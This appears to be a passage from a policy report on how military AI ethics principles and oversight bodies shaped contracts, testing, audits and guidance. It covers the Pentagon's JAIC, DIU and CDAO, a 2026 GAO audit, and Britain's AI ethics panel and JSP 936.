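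DARPA has since tried to spread this approach. Tompkins described work on resources to help staff handle disruptive technologies more responsibly, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI*. DARPA also asked outsiders for ideas in its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies*, but only for information and planning, and it could not turn the responses into binding contracts.

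It is hard to find a recorded case in which an ELSI adviser changed a study's protocol, the written plan that researchers must follow. DARPA's Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS) program, which studied psychiatric illness, shows why. Defense Media Network reported that its researchers recruited people with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes in their brains for treatment. These volunteers did not need brain surgery purely for research.

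An ethics adviser might well have recommended this design, but there are other explanations. Regulators had already approved the clinical devices, which made them convenient to use. Up to half of these patients also had symptoms such as anxiety or depression, so they suited the research scientifically. Under US rules, research ethics committees must reduce risk, where appropriate, by having researchers use procedures patients are already undergoing for treatment. Without an earlier draft of the protocol or a record of the advice, nobody can tell which reason decided the design. DARPA's advisers may still have changed other studies through emails and meetings that outsiders cannot see.

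### Committees that can refuse

Research ethics committees in the United States are called institutional review boards (IRBs). The Department of Defense follows the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects. When a study needs review, the IRB can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. It can also suspend a study that is under way. The institution's leaders may stop a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

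Before approving a study, the board must find that researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. It also checks that subjects are chosen fairly and can give informed consent. For troops, the Pentagon adds a rule that superiors may not influence their decision to take part.

The Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee has a similar role in Britain. When the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors research on people, the committee must approve it before it begins. Scientific reviewers assess the design first, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. By contrast, the ministry gave its AI ethics panel no authority over individual projects.

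Enhancement makes these committees' work harder. *Neurotechnology Takes Human Research Ethics to New Frontiers* (2020) warned that any American board might one day have to judge a study meant to make healthy people smarter or mentally quicker. A patient may accept a risky implant in the hope of relief from an illness, but a healthy soldier has nothing to treat, and much of the benefit may go to the army.

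When an implant study ends, someone also has to decide whether to remove the device and who will look after the volunteer. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, published in February 2026, gives researchers and ethics committees practical recommendations, based partly on earlier work about removing such devices. It could help a committee turn the French aim of reversibility into specific questions about a protocol.

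These committees have strong powers but a narrow task. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, when weighing the study's risks. If scientists wanted to test a drug that dulls compassion, a board could demand a lower dose to protect the volunteers, but the danger to civilians in a later war would fall outside its task. The French advisory committee would oppose the drug because of that danger, but it could not stop the trial.

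Approving a trial is also different from approving use in the field. The Defence Ethics Committee noted that French military doctors have special authority to prescribe substances before they are licensed for sale. A research ethics committee may have no say when a doctor prescribes a drug as part of an operation rather than a study.

### How a refusal changes a trial

A hypothetical British study shows how this power works. Army scientists want to know whether a stimulant improves soldiers' shooting decisions after 60 hours without sleep. They plan to give the drug to 64 soldiers and a placebo to another 64. Commanders will choose the volunteers, and the final test will use live ammunition.

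The research ethics committee refuses to approve the protocol. Its members object that soldiers cannot easily refuse their commander and that exhausted people should not handle live ammunition. They will reconsider if the scientists recruit without officers present, use a shooting simulator, limit sleep loss to 40 hours, and check the volunteers' health for three months afterward.

The scientists accept, but only 40 soldiers volunteer. The original design needed 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, defined as half a standard deviation in soldiers' scores. The scientists decide to test each soldier twice, once with the drug and once with the placebo, in random order and several weeks apart. Comparing each soldier's two scores removes much of the variation between people. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, the new design needs only 34 soldiers for the same chance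 of detecting the effect.

The change adds a risk, because each volunteer now has to go without sleep twice. The committee reviews this risk and approves the protocol, and the study starts seven months late. A reader with both versions of the protocol and the committee's letter can tell which changes the committee obtained. If the stimulant then performs badly and the army drops it, the committee deserves credit for a safer trial but not for the cancellation, which was due to the test results.

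### Why enhancement is easier to judge than autonomy

Investigators can observe enhancement more easily than autonomy. Whether an army has put chips in its soldiers is a yes-or-no question, but two experts can examine the same drone and disagree about how autonomous it is. Soldiers usually know when they have had an operation or taken a pill, and can complain to a doctor, lawyer or journalist. Doctors also keep medical records. By contrast, a programmer can change how a weapon picks its targets without the operator noticing.

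France also has an unusually good baseline, because the committee recorded which enhancements French forces were using in 2020. The committee looked about ten years ahead, and Bourgois, writing for IRSEM, expected an update after roughly that long. An investigator could then check which listed enhancements had entered service, and whether each had the doctrine, medical follow-up and consent rules the committee wanted.

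If the forces had no implants in 2030, that would still be weak evidence that the opinion had changed anything. Parly said in 2020 that the forces had no plans for them, and existing medical law might also have prevented their use. Stronger evidence would be a case in which commanders wanted a stimulant or implant and the ministry rejected it for a reason found only in the opinion. Medical confidentiality could hide such a case from outsiders.

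Evidence that advisory bodies influenced enhancement programs would also be weaker evidence of influence over autonomous weapons than it seems. Armed forces have their own reasons to protect the soldiers they must recruit, deploy and later care for. The people an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake are usually outside the armed forces, and nobody asks for their consent. A developer can improve a targeting program using recorded images without experimenting on anyone. If testers later study how operators use the program, a research ethics committee may review the study, but it will mainly consider the risks to the operators, not to the people the weapon might attack.

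## The principles in American contracts, tests and audits

The Pentagon included its AI Ethical Principles in a March 2020 request for bids to supply AI for combat operations, within weeks of adopting them, according to a news story republished by SDQuebec. JAIC, the Pentagon's AI center at the time, released the request under its Joint Warfighting initiative. JAIC had also announced its first "lethality project" for that year under the same initiative, so the principles could have affected systems close to the use of force.

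### The Joint Warfighting contract

FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* reported that JAIC put the principles in the statement of work, which describes what the contractor has to do. A JAIC spokesman, Arlo Abrahamson, said its policy staff would guide companies throughout purchasing and development on areas where it expected them to comply. This sounded firmer than the "non-obligatory language" that Shanahan, JAIC's director, had mentioned in February. But JAIC did not publish the tender and declined to say what guidance it was giving contractors, so outsiders cannot tell what a company had to prove or what would happen if it fell short.

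In May 2020 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won the work, a five-year task order worth $800 million, according to GSA (2020), the federal government's purchasing agency. Nand Mulchandani, JAIC's chief technology officer, thought this was one of the first times the department had tried to put its ethics policies into practice. He described a "huge internal debate" about how to build the principles into code, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

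The link between the board's advice and this contract is unusually direct. The tender named the principles and came a few weeks after their adoption. Doubleday (2020), in *Pentagon to distill broad AI principles into guidance, including new contracting language*, reported that officials had also promised new contract language and testing measures on the day they announced the principles. If the statement of work gave Booz Allen a duty it could fail to meet, the board's influence had reached contract terms, the third of the four levels. The $800 million price is weak evidence of how strong that influence was, because it covered the AI work as a whole.

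JAIC also ran a pilot program that taught the principles to "Responsible AI Champions" from different jobs across the department. They would then return to their teams, look for ways to apply the principles and report any concerns. These people might matter more than a contract clause because they can object while a design is still easy to change. JAIC did not say how many took part.

### Contracts for testing and data

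In February 2021 JAIC invited bids for AI test and evaluation services that any part of the department could order. It set a spending limit of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The board had recommended better testing of AI, but JAIC's testing chief, Jane Pinelis, said she wanted the contract to connect companies with the troops who needed their technology, since many promising prototypes never reach the field. The department might have bought these services even without any ethics principles.

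A second JAIC contract, for preparing the data used to train AI, is more clearly connected to the principles. According to JAIC's *Enabling AI Data Readiness in the Department of Defense*, every order would include a task requiring the contractor to show how its products applied the principles or helped reduce ethical risks. The contract also covered tools for finding bias in data and checks for missing groups or objects.

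A company labeling photographs of military trucks, for example, might have to show that its collection included trucks in snow as well as in desert. A model trained only on desert images could fail in winter, and testers might miss the problem if they used similar images. Here the principle of reducing unintended bias leads to a product that an official can inspect. The weakness is that JAIC also let contractors satisfy the task by helping to mitigate ethical risks in general, which is much easier to demonstrate than a representative set of photographs.

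In a separate review of federal AI purchases, GAO reported that defense officials were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing, because department policy did not require it. An official writing a new contract might therefore never learn that another office had tried the same clause and found it useless.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

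The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys prototypes from commercial companies, gave project teams more detailed guidance than JAIC did. It began work in March 2020 and published its Responsible AI guidelines in November 2021. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University helped write them, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). A spokesperson for the unit called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" and hoped they would also influence how companies behaved outside defense work.

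According to MeriTalk, teams work through the guidelines in three phases as they plan a system for a given problem, write and evaluate the code, and put the system to use. In each phase, they fill in worksheets on the technology, the people it might harm and how the harm might happen. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes how this went with 11 companies building prototypes for the unit that year.

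The company's engineers drafted the answers. A program manager, a technical expert and the unit's own Responsible AI staff then reviewed them. The unit estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, or six to 18 hours over the three phases, although risky projects could need far more. At first, some companies sent answers too short for anyone to judge whether they had followed the principles.

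One company did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets about its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and explained that it needed only a description of the company's measurements, not the source code. This settled the company's concerns. In this small case, officials used one of the principles to obtain information that a contractor had wanted to withhold.

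A contract could oblige a company to follow the guidelines, and the unit's acceptance of a completed worksheet usually counted as proof that it had. However, the unit cared more about exposing problems than about compliance, and considered the process successful if the team had identified and recorded a problem, even if nobody had solved it. A company could therefore record that its software often mistook tractors for tanks, complete the worksheet properly and still deliver the software.

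The unit had a reasonable motive for this approach, since companies that expect punishment for admitting a weakness are likely to hide it. But the approach leaves the military customer to decide what to do about the weakness, and that customer has to read the worksheet, understand the danger and be willing to delay its own project.

Funding was another obstacle. The unit advised officials to put Responsible AI work in the first statement of work so companies could include it in their prices and schedules. It found that military customers rarely set aside funds to monitor a model after deployment and often had to rely on the company to monitor itself. As far as the unit knew, no one in the defense establishment had yet audited an AI system in use.

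The unit reported that companies with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and it suggested treating that grasp as a sign of competence when choosing among bidders. This is weak evidence that the worksheets improved anything, because there were only 11 companies and skilled ones would probably write better software and better worksheets anyway. Still, if the department favored such bidders, companies would have a commercial reason to take the principles seriously.

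### The CDAO and its toolkit

The Pentagon was meanwhile reorganizing its AI offices. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks ordered JAIC to merge with the department's chief data officer, its analytics office and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technology specialists. The new organization, the CDAO, began work on 1 February 2022 and took over JAIC's duties. According to GAO, it reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. That move put the officials in charge of Responsible AI one step further from the top of the department.

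The CDAO built a Responsible AI toolkit as part of the 2022 plan. It contains worksheets, software and sample documents, including the Defense Innovation Unit's material. In 2024 the web version was still a basic first release and listed more than 70 tools and practices from industry, according to CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024).

The Department of Defense sets out the first stage in detail in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. A team building software to spot armored vehicles in drone video, for example, would take these steps before designing it:

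1. **Learn from earlier projects.** The team looks for similar systems and records of past incidents. It notes the lessons and plans how to save its own for later teams.
2. **Work out which rules apply.** It lists the relevant laws, policies and ethical frameworks, explains its choices in writing and plans any legal review. It also identifies the senior people accountable for ethical, legal and safety risks.
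3. **Identify who has a stake.** This includes operators, technical experts and people affected less directly. If the team cannot consult a group, such as villagers who live where the drones will fly, it looks for someone who can represent their view.
4. **Define the use.** The team describes the problem, the intended uses and their limits, and how it would notice misuse. It decides how much direct human control the system needs and which automated decisions a person must approve.
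5. **Decide whether to continue.** The team checks that the project is feasible and that suitable data exist. It chooses a way to measure alignment with the AI Ethical Principles and confirms that it has the approvals it needs.

The fourth step could change a design the most. If the team decides that a person must confirm every vehicle before the software passes its location to a gun crew, the programmers have to build a confirmation screen and the testers have to test it. But the team itself chooses the level of control. No answer in this first stage automatically stops a project, and the last step depends on another official having the power to withhold approval.

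The department's internal watchdog noted that the toolkit was voluntary. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviewers to check that an AI weapon is consistent with the principles. In *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, the department's CDAO presented the toolkit as a way for programs to show reviewers that consistency, both before development and before fielding. The CDAO hoped to test the requirement on autonomous weapons and then extend it to other policies.

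A weapons program that used the toolkit for this purpose would leave records that an investigator could use to compare the team's first answers with the finished weapon and see whether the reviewers had demanded changes. Directive 3000.09 also told the CDAO to issue guidance on testing, which could help make the team's answers measurable. An answer such as "operators will understand the system" can be tested only when someone specifies which operators will be tested, how much training they will have had, and how many of the system's mistakes they must explain correctly.

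### Looking for a system that changed

The Defense Innovation Unit had the closest contact with engineers, but its 2022 review names no system that was redesigned, delayed or cancelled because of the principles.

John Stockton, a co-founder of Quantifind, a software company that took part in an early trial of the guidelines, came closest to claiming an effect of this kind. He said that they helped identify "potentially show-stopping issues" in advance, and dealing with such an issue would normally require a design change. Quantifind had worked on a project to counter foreign influence operations, one of the unit's two case studies, according to the company's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”*. But Stockton spoke in general terms in the unit's own announcement, which Soldier Systems reprinted as *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes ‘Responsible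 AI Guidelines’*, and a company has reason to praise a customer's program.

The unit was also working with the Navy to buy tools for monitoring AI models and explaining their results. It had found that companies often gave such tools low priority because they lacked staff or found the tools complicated to add to existing software. If the Navy paid for the tools and required companies to use them, the principles would affect spending and probably the software too. The unit described this as work in progress and hoped the Navy would build the tools into its software system.

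Some changes could have happened without leaving a public record. An engineer who discovers a flaw while filling in a worksheet may fix it and describe the work as routine. The unit also treated completed worksheets as confidential. This promise helped companies to be candid, but it meant the public could not see the documents that would best show whether the guidelines had made a difference.

Kamminga, the ethics researcher, doubted in 2022 that the guidelines would slow anyone down. The unit's experience is a partial answer to that doubt, because the process placed a "considerable" demand on staff even though the unit tried to keep it light. But a project can handle extra paperwork without changing its product or missing its delivery date.

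### Directives that remained drafts

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, published in November 2024, covered the CDAO's work from January 2023 to June 2024. The investigators had intended to examine how the office made policy and how it bought and developed AI products. They found so much of the policy unfinished that they concentrated on that and left the products for a possible later study. As a result, the evaluation did not examine the office's purchases, which could have shown whether the principles affected them.

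Hicks had ordered the CDAO and another office to issue a directive by 1 June 2022 setting out the CDAO's duties. Two years after that deadline, the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to handle new policies.

The delay caused confusion. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO, and the drafts would have replaced or cancelled only six of those documents. An engineer looking for the office that could interpret an AI rule might have found the name of one that no longer existed.

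The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the inspector general's recommendations. It accepted that the department might not be using AI effectively, but thought the main cause was the department's division into separate organizations. By then the CDAO had completed a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy, so the inspector general closed the recommendation about that plan.

The CDAO's charter came out in November 2024, more than two years late. According to GAO, a companion policy on the roles of other defense offices was still unfinished in August 2026, and officials expected to complete it by April 2027. The department's move of the CDAO in August 2025 reopened questions of responsibility that the charter had partly settled, and the department had to revise the charter.

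The department applied the principles despite these delays. Directive 3000.09 already covered autonomous weapons, and JAIC and the Defense Innovation Unit had used the principles in contracts without waiting for a charter. But teams working on other kinds of AI had less reason to treat the principles as an order. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who led the later audit, said the 2021 memorandum on Responsible AI is "not a department instruction" but a signal of what the department thought its staff should do.

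### The October 2026 audit

On 14 October 2026 GAO published an audit of how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI program. The Senate had requested the audit in a report accompanying the defense bill for 2025. Auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department, asking each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on an AI news blog, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

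The projects included software that recognizes targets and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, though officials thought the true total was higher. The survey covered fewer than 3% of those 378, and GAO warned that the results could not represent the department as a whole. The respondents worked on the projects they described, so they knew more than an outsider would but had a reason to present the work favorably.

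The table shows their main answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine of the 10 organizations had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven of the 10 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Risks in operations | Six respondents had identified some, and four had not |
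| Requirements | Four said that none for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected continuous monitoring, and three did not know |

The figure for oversight bodies is the most favorable, but it shows only that organizations had created such bodies in their guidance or started to do so. A committee can exist without meeting or refusing anything. A team that tests its system thoroughly should find some risks, so finding them is not necessarily a bad sign. The four respondents who had identified none may have had safer or early-stage projects, or may not have looked hard enough.

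The answers on requirements seem more serious. Testers usually check a system against its written requirements, so they may never test for a quality that nobody wrote down. NPR described the four answers slightly differently, reporting that the requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets." Either description could make the projects sound worse than they were. The tenets are the six areas of work in the 2021 memorandum, and several concern how the department organizes itself. A requirement for target recognition software would not normally cover cooperation with allies or workforce training. A project could lack any requirement based on the tenets and still have strict ones for accuracy and human control.

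The three uncertain answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, at least for projects near deployment. An AI model can become less accurate when an enemy changes its camouflage or a new sensor produces slightly different images, so somebody has to keep checking its accuracy after the original tests. The Defense Innovation Unit had already reported in 2022 that customers rarely paid for such monitoring.

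Two respondents described practical obstacles to applying the principles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. This could leave teams without the tools on some of the projects that outsiders are least able to check. The Air Force reported having too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. A project team probably could not fix either problem alone.

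### Missing staff and a council that stopped meeting

The audit also covered the central offices that were supposed to help project teams. Under the 2022 plan, parts of the department carry out most of the work, while the CDAO provides policy, guidance and coordination. According to EconoTimes, CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as incomplete, almost four years after the department issued the plan. The count is a rough measure because appointing an official counts the same as developing a difficult test.

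Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division could employ 10 people from 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The department counted 126 AI uses that month for each of those three employees. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during the latest reorganization. The creation of the posts is evidence of influence at the third level, but the department left most of them empty.

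The Responsible AI Working Council should have made up for some of this shortage by letting different parts of the department share solutions. It had been their permanent forum since 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risks. Staff in four parts of the department told the auditors that working together might have eased problems they faced during this period.

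The lapse in the council's meetings made the policy harder to follow. In the two examples Bot Mutiny gives, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn about other services' practices while building its own oversight system. The council has since resumed meeting, but it could easily lapse again because it still has no charter fixing its duties or how often it must meet.

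The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, during or just after this gap. Some respondents might have given better answers if the council had been meeting. The survey also came before the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which put speed first, so it is a poor guide to the strategy's effects, although GAO updated its summaries of the projects through March 2026.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Its response to older recommendations gives a better idea of how quickly it acts. The department still had not finished defining the AI roles of its different offices, as GAO had recommended in March 2022. In an earlier report on the workforce, GAO had also asked for a timeline for identifying the department's AI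 staff. The department partially agreed, but in 2024 it said that it needed more money to complete this work. GAO now wants Congress to consider requiring the department to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

### How much of this was the board's doing

The audit is easier to use for judging the Pentagon than for judging the Defense Innovation Board. The auditors compared projects with the 2021 memorandum and the 2022 plan, which officials wrote after the board had finished its work. The five principles connect the board's advice to those documents, but the board did not propose the 64 tasks. A task may be incomplete because the department lost interest or could not hire enough people, even if the board's advice was sound. Still, the board bears a little responsibility for leaving the department free to delay, because it did not set budgets or deadlines for its recommendations.

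Completed tasks are not necessarily evidence of the board's influence either. A project that tests its software carefully may be following the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons or good engineering practice. The board would deserve credit for a requirement only if it was based on one of the principles and similar projects had lacked it before 2020.

An audit can still limit what the board's supporters can reasonably claim. If nobody turned the principles into requirements, monitoring or design decisions on a project, the board's advice probably had little effect on it. The audit gives some reason to suspect this in several cases, although the survey was too small and the questions too broad to settle the matter even for those 10 projects. It also shows that the department followed up on the advice with jobs, committees and tools, which would be odd if it had wanted only an endorsement in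 2020.

Even perfect compliance would also not show that the rules were good enough. *Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, called the Biden administration's rules on AI risk "inadequate to begin with". If this is right, a project could complete every task in the plan and still endanger civilians. An auditor who checks only whether officials carried out their policy would not detect that the policy was inadequate.

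The audit itself is modest evidence for Kamminga's argument that public commitments can bind. The department had published its principles, a memorandum and a list of tasks, so the Senate could ask for an account of them and auditors could count what was missing. Officials then had to admit that their council had stopped meeting and that most of the division's jobs were vacant. They might have faced an audit of military AI anyway, but without a published plan they could more easily have said that everything was on schedule.

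The Air Force's complaint about proprietary models would make a good test of whether the principles influence purchases. The principles require relevant personnel to understand how AI systems work, while companies may prefer to keep their data and algorithms secret. If the Air Force turned down an otherwise suitable model for this reason, or paid more for one that its staff could examine, the principle would have affected the purchase. The Air Force could also follow the worksheet approach without changing what it bought, by choosing the proprietary model and recording the lack of transparency as a known problem.

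## The records of Britain's AI ethics panel

The minutes of Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel show advisers commenting on policy while officials were still writing it, whereas GAO's audit measured what the Pentagon had done years after the Defense Innovation Board finished its work. The minutes cover eleven meetings between 1 March 2021 and 3 December 2025. Officials had promised quarterly meetings, which would have meant about twenty in that period. Three times, the gap between meetings was about nine months. Meetings usually lasted one and a half to two hours, so the panel met for roughly 20 hours in almost five years.

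### The draft principles, March 2021

Officials had already drafted five ethical principles when the panel first met. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), they had consulted more than 120 people from over 80 organizations. They worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that had also helped to create the panel, according to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

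The members discussed the drafts twice in March 2021. The Ministry of Defence published the final versions in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022. The table compares the main comments from the first meeting with the final text.

| Draft principle | Members' comments | Final principle, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Unclear and too close to the law of war; should mention military necessity | Human-centricity: assess good and bad effects on people, "taking account of military necessity" | Largely taken up |
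| Accountability | Separate it from responsibility; give human control its own principle | Responsibility: clear human responsibility, accountability for outcomes and defined means of control | New heading, but control stayed inside the same principle |
| Explainability and understanding | Say more about what different uses require | Understanding: the relevant people must understand the system, and its design must help them | Taken up with examples of what people may need to know |
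| Bias and harm mitigation | Too much stress on bias; too narrow an idea of harm | Same name; covers privacy and unintended military harm as well as bias | Partly taken up |
| Reliability | Leave out trust, which is hard to measure | Systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Trust appears only in the explanation |

The final principles also closely match some smaller points that panel members raised. The ministry's chief scientific adviser, who sat on the panel, objected to the vague phrase "where reasonably possible", and the final principles do not contain it. At the second meeting, recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), members discussed whether the first principle should cover environmental damage, and the final text mentions "environmental impacts". In October 2021 officials told the panel that they had made "minor wording changes"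 because of its written comments, which is direct evidence that the panel influenced wording.

The ministry was less receptive to ideas that would have constrained it more. Nick Colosimo, the BAE Systems engineer, wanted the principles to state how much risk of failure was acceptable for a given military need. The policy mentions "performance thresholds" but doesn't set any. Richard Moyes of Article 36 asked for the principles for weapons to be clearly separated from those for everything else, and the ministry's permanent secretary agreed, but the ministry kept a single set for all uses "from battlespace to back office".

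Members did not always ask for more restraint. Merel Ekelhof, who worked at JAIC in the United States and sat on the panel in a personal capacity, thought the drafts read like a list of burdens and should present ethics as a way to make AI effective. The published policy promised to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, though the ministry may already have favored that approach.

The British principles are stricter than the American ones in one respect: they require accountability for the "outcomes" of AI systems, a word that the Pentagon's lawyers had removed from the Defense Innovation Board's text. The minutes do not record any panel member asking for this, so it may have come from the officials, CDEI or someone else they consulted. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, also commented on drafts of the AI strategy that the ministry published alongside the principles.

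According to the 2022 policy, the panel was not involved in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. The ministry decided without the panel that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide this by setting a weapon's limits in advance, without watching each attack. The ministry gave the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, where the ship's weapons may have to fire faster than a human could react.

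### Calls to move to implementation

In October 2021 the panel's new chair, Laurence Lee, said that the ministry must turn from principles to implementation. Members suggested that officials publish the panel's membership and check whether current AI projects were following the principles, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021). They also discussed whether an independent body should do the checking.

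The ministry listed the members in the 2022 policy, eight months later than planned because it had postponed the document. It did not report on how projects were applying the principles until 2023. The officials also agreed to review what the policy would say about autonomous weapons. A point the members raised just before this is redacted, so it is unclear whether they had asked for more on the subject, less, or nothing.

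The principles were already public when the panel met for the fourth time in July 2022, and members had many ideas for applying them. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022) records that Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics, proposed legal and ethical checklists, while Colosimo suggested a "heatmap of compliance" covering each stage of a system's life. Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford professor, preferred a method for weighing trade-offs to detailed instructions. Members also asked for a collection of past successes and failures, and the ministry later began a set of case studies.

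The members then discussed their own future. Most wanted to remain a "community of expertise" because this protected their independence and allowed open discussion. They also noted that members with formal powers over policy would have to declare their interests in companies. But the UK Ministry of Defence's terms of reference already required members to disclose conflicts of interest, which the ministry had promised to publish. In May 2024 officials were still planning to compile a list of them.

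At the fifth meeting, in April 2023, an official presented a draft on implementation whose title the Ministry of Defence has redacted. Moyes said there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction", according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023). Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs a consulting firm, pointed out that people could still use a system unethically even if it met every safety requirement. Peter Lee suggested that any annual report by the panel should include dissenting views, which would make it less uniform but more credible.

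The redacted draft may have been an early version of JSP 936. Chris Moore-Bick, the official who presented it, described it as "characterising an idealised end state", and the ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" in its cover note. Officials said in January 2024 that they had been developing JSP 936 over the previous year. If the draft was an early version, the panel saw the rules about a year before they took effect, early enough to change them.

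### Taddeo and the House of Lords

Eight days after that meeting, Taddeo told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the panel was a good effort in the right direction, but that in a 90-minute discussion "we did not even scratch the surface" of many issues (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said members had so far only received drafts and given feedback on them.

The minutes mostly support her account. The members had also discussed use cases and raised subjects of their own, but the ministry had not asked them to judge a real project.

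Taddeo hoped that nobody would consider the panel sufficient to ensure ethical behavior. She wanted another body to lead on putting the principles into practice, "a panel with a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations", according to Drone Wars UK. Her proposal is consistent with the members' preference in 2022 for staying informal, because the new body would be separate, with its own remit and high standards of openness. She also worried that practitioners working alone would miss conflicts between the principles and reduce them to simple operational measures.

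The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee heard 35 witnesses, including the minister for defense procurement and Paul Lincoln, who then chaired the panel. Both appeared at a September 2023 session, recorded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). In December 2023, the committee concluded that the ministry's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". The ministry had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but Drone Wars UK reported that the committee had "not found this yet to be the case".

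The ministry gave its most specific reply on openness in a November 2023 letter to the committee. It said it was considering publishing the panel's terms, membership and minutes, and possibly an annual transparency report (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, 2024). In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers also warned that adversaries might misuse AI and described their work with allies on international norms.

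The UK Ministry of Defence's web page for the panel now has the first three but does not list a transparency report. Taddeo told the Lords that openness came up "whenever we meet", but the ministry promised to publish minutes only after Drone Wars UK and the Lords had taken up the matter. Outside pressure seems to have determined the timing of the releases, though the members' advice probably helped officials choose what to include.

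Taddeo also gave the panel a paper on an ethics board with decision-making powers. The board would decide how fully a project had to satisfy each ethical requirement, with less tolerance for shortfalls where the risk was greater. In January 2024 officials told the panel that they were considering the paper's lessons, but they did not commit to creating the board.

### What JSP 936 requires of a project

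The ministry issued JSP 936 internally in the spring of 2024 and published it that November as the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to AI in weapons, intelligence, planning and personnel work, but not to everyday tools such as search engines. The word "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice. A project team has to do the following:

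1. Before design begins, take legal advice and identify everyone the system could affect, including the people it might be used to attack. Assess the effects on each group.
2. Carry out an ethical risk assessment, and repeat it if changes to the project alter its risks.
3. Rate the risk by its likelihood and impact. The armed service or agency running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to senior committees for the whole ministry, and severe or critical ones to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, a minister.
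4. State who controls the system, how they do so, and who is accountable for its use. Inform the organization's Responsible AI Senior Officer if the risk is medium or high.
5. Define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Test it across those conditions and at their limits, and show that it behaves safely outside them. Keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate.
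6. Monitor the system in use. If it is causing severe harm, or significant harm is imminent, halt its development or use safely until the risks are under control.

The last rule is the strongest. It could delay a program or take a weapon out of service, which is the fourth level of influence, and it makes no exception for military urgency. But only the ministry's own staff, not outside advisers, can order a halt, and there is no public record of them using the rule.

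One weakness of the approval system is that teams rate projects by "residual" risk, which assumes that the safeguards work as intended. Suppose software picks out people near a military base for guards to stop and search, and it often flags harmless passersby. The team rates the risk as moderate because it assumes that a guard will check every alert carefully, so the project can go ahead without review by the ministry's senior committees. If tired guards simply follow the software, a high-risk project will have gone ahead without the senior review it needed.

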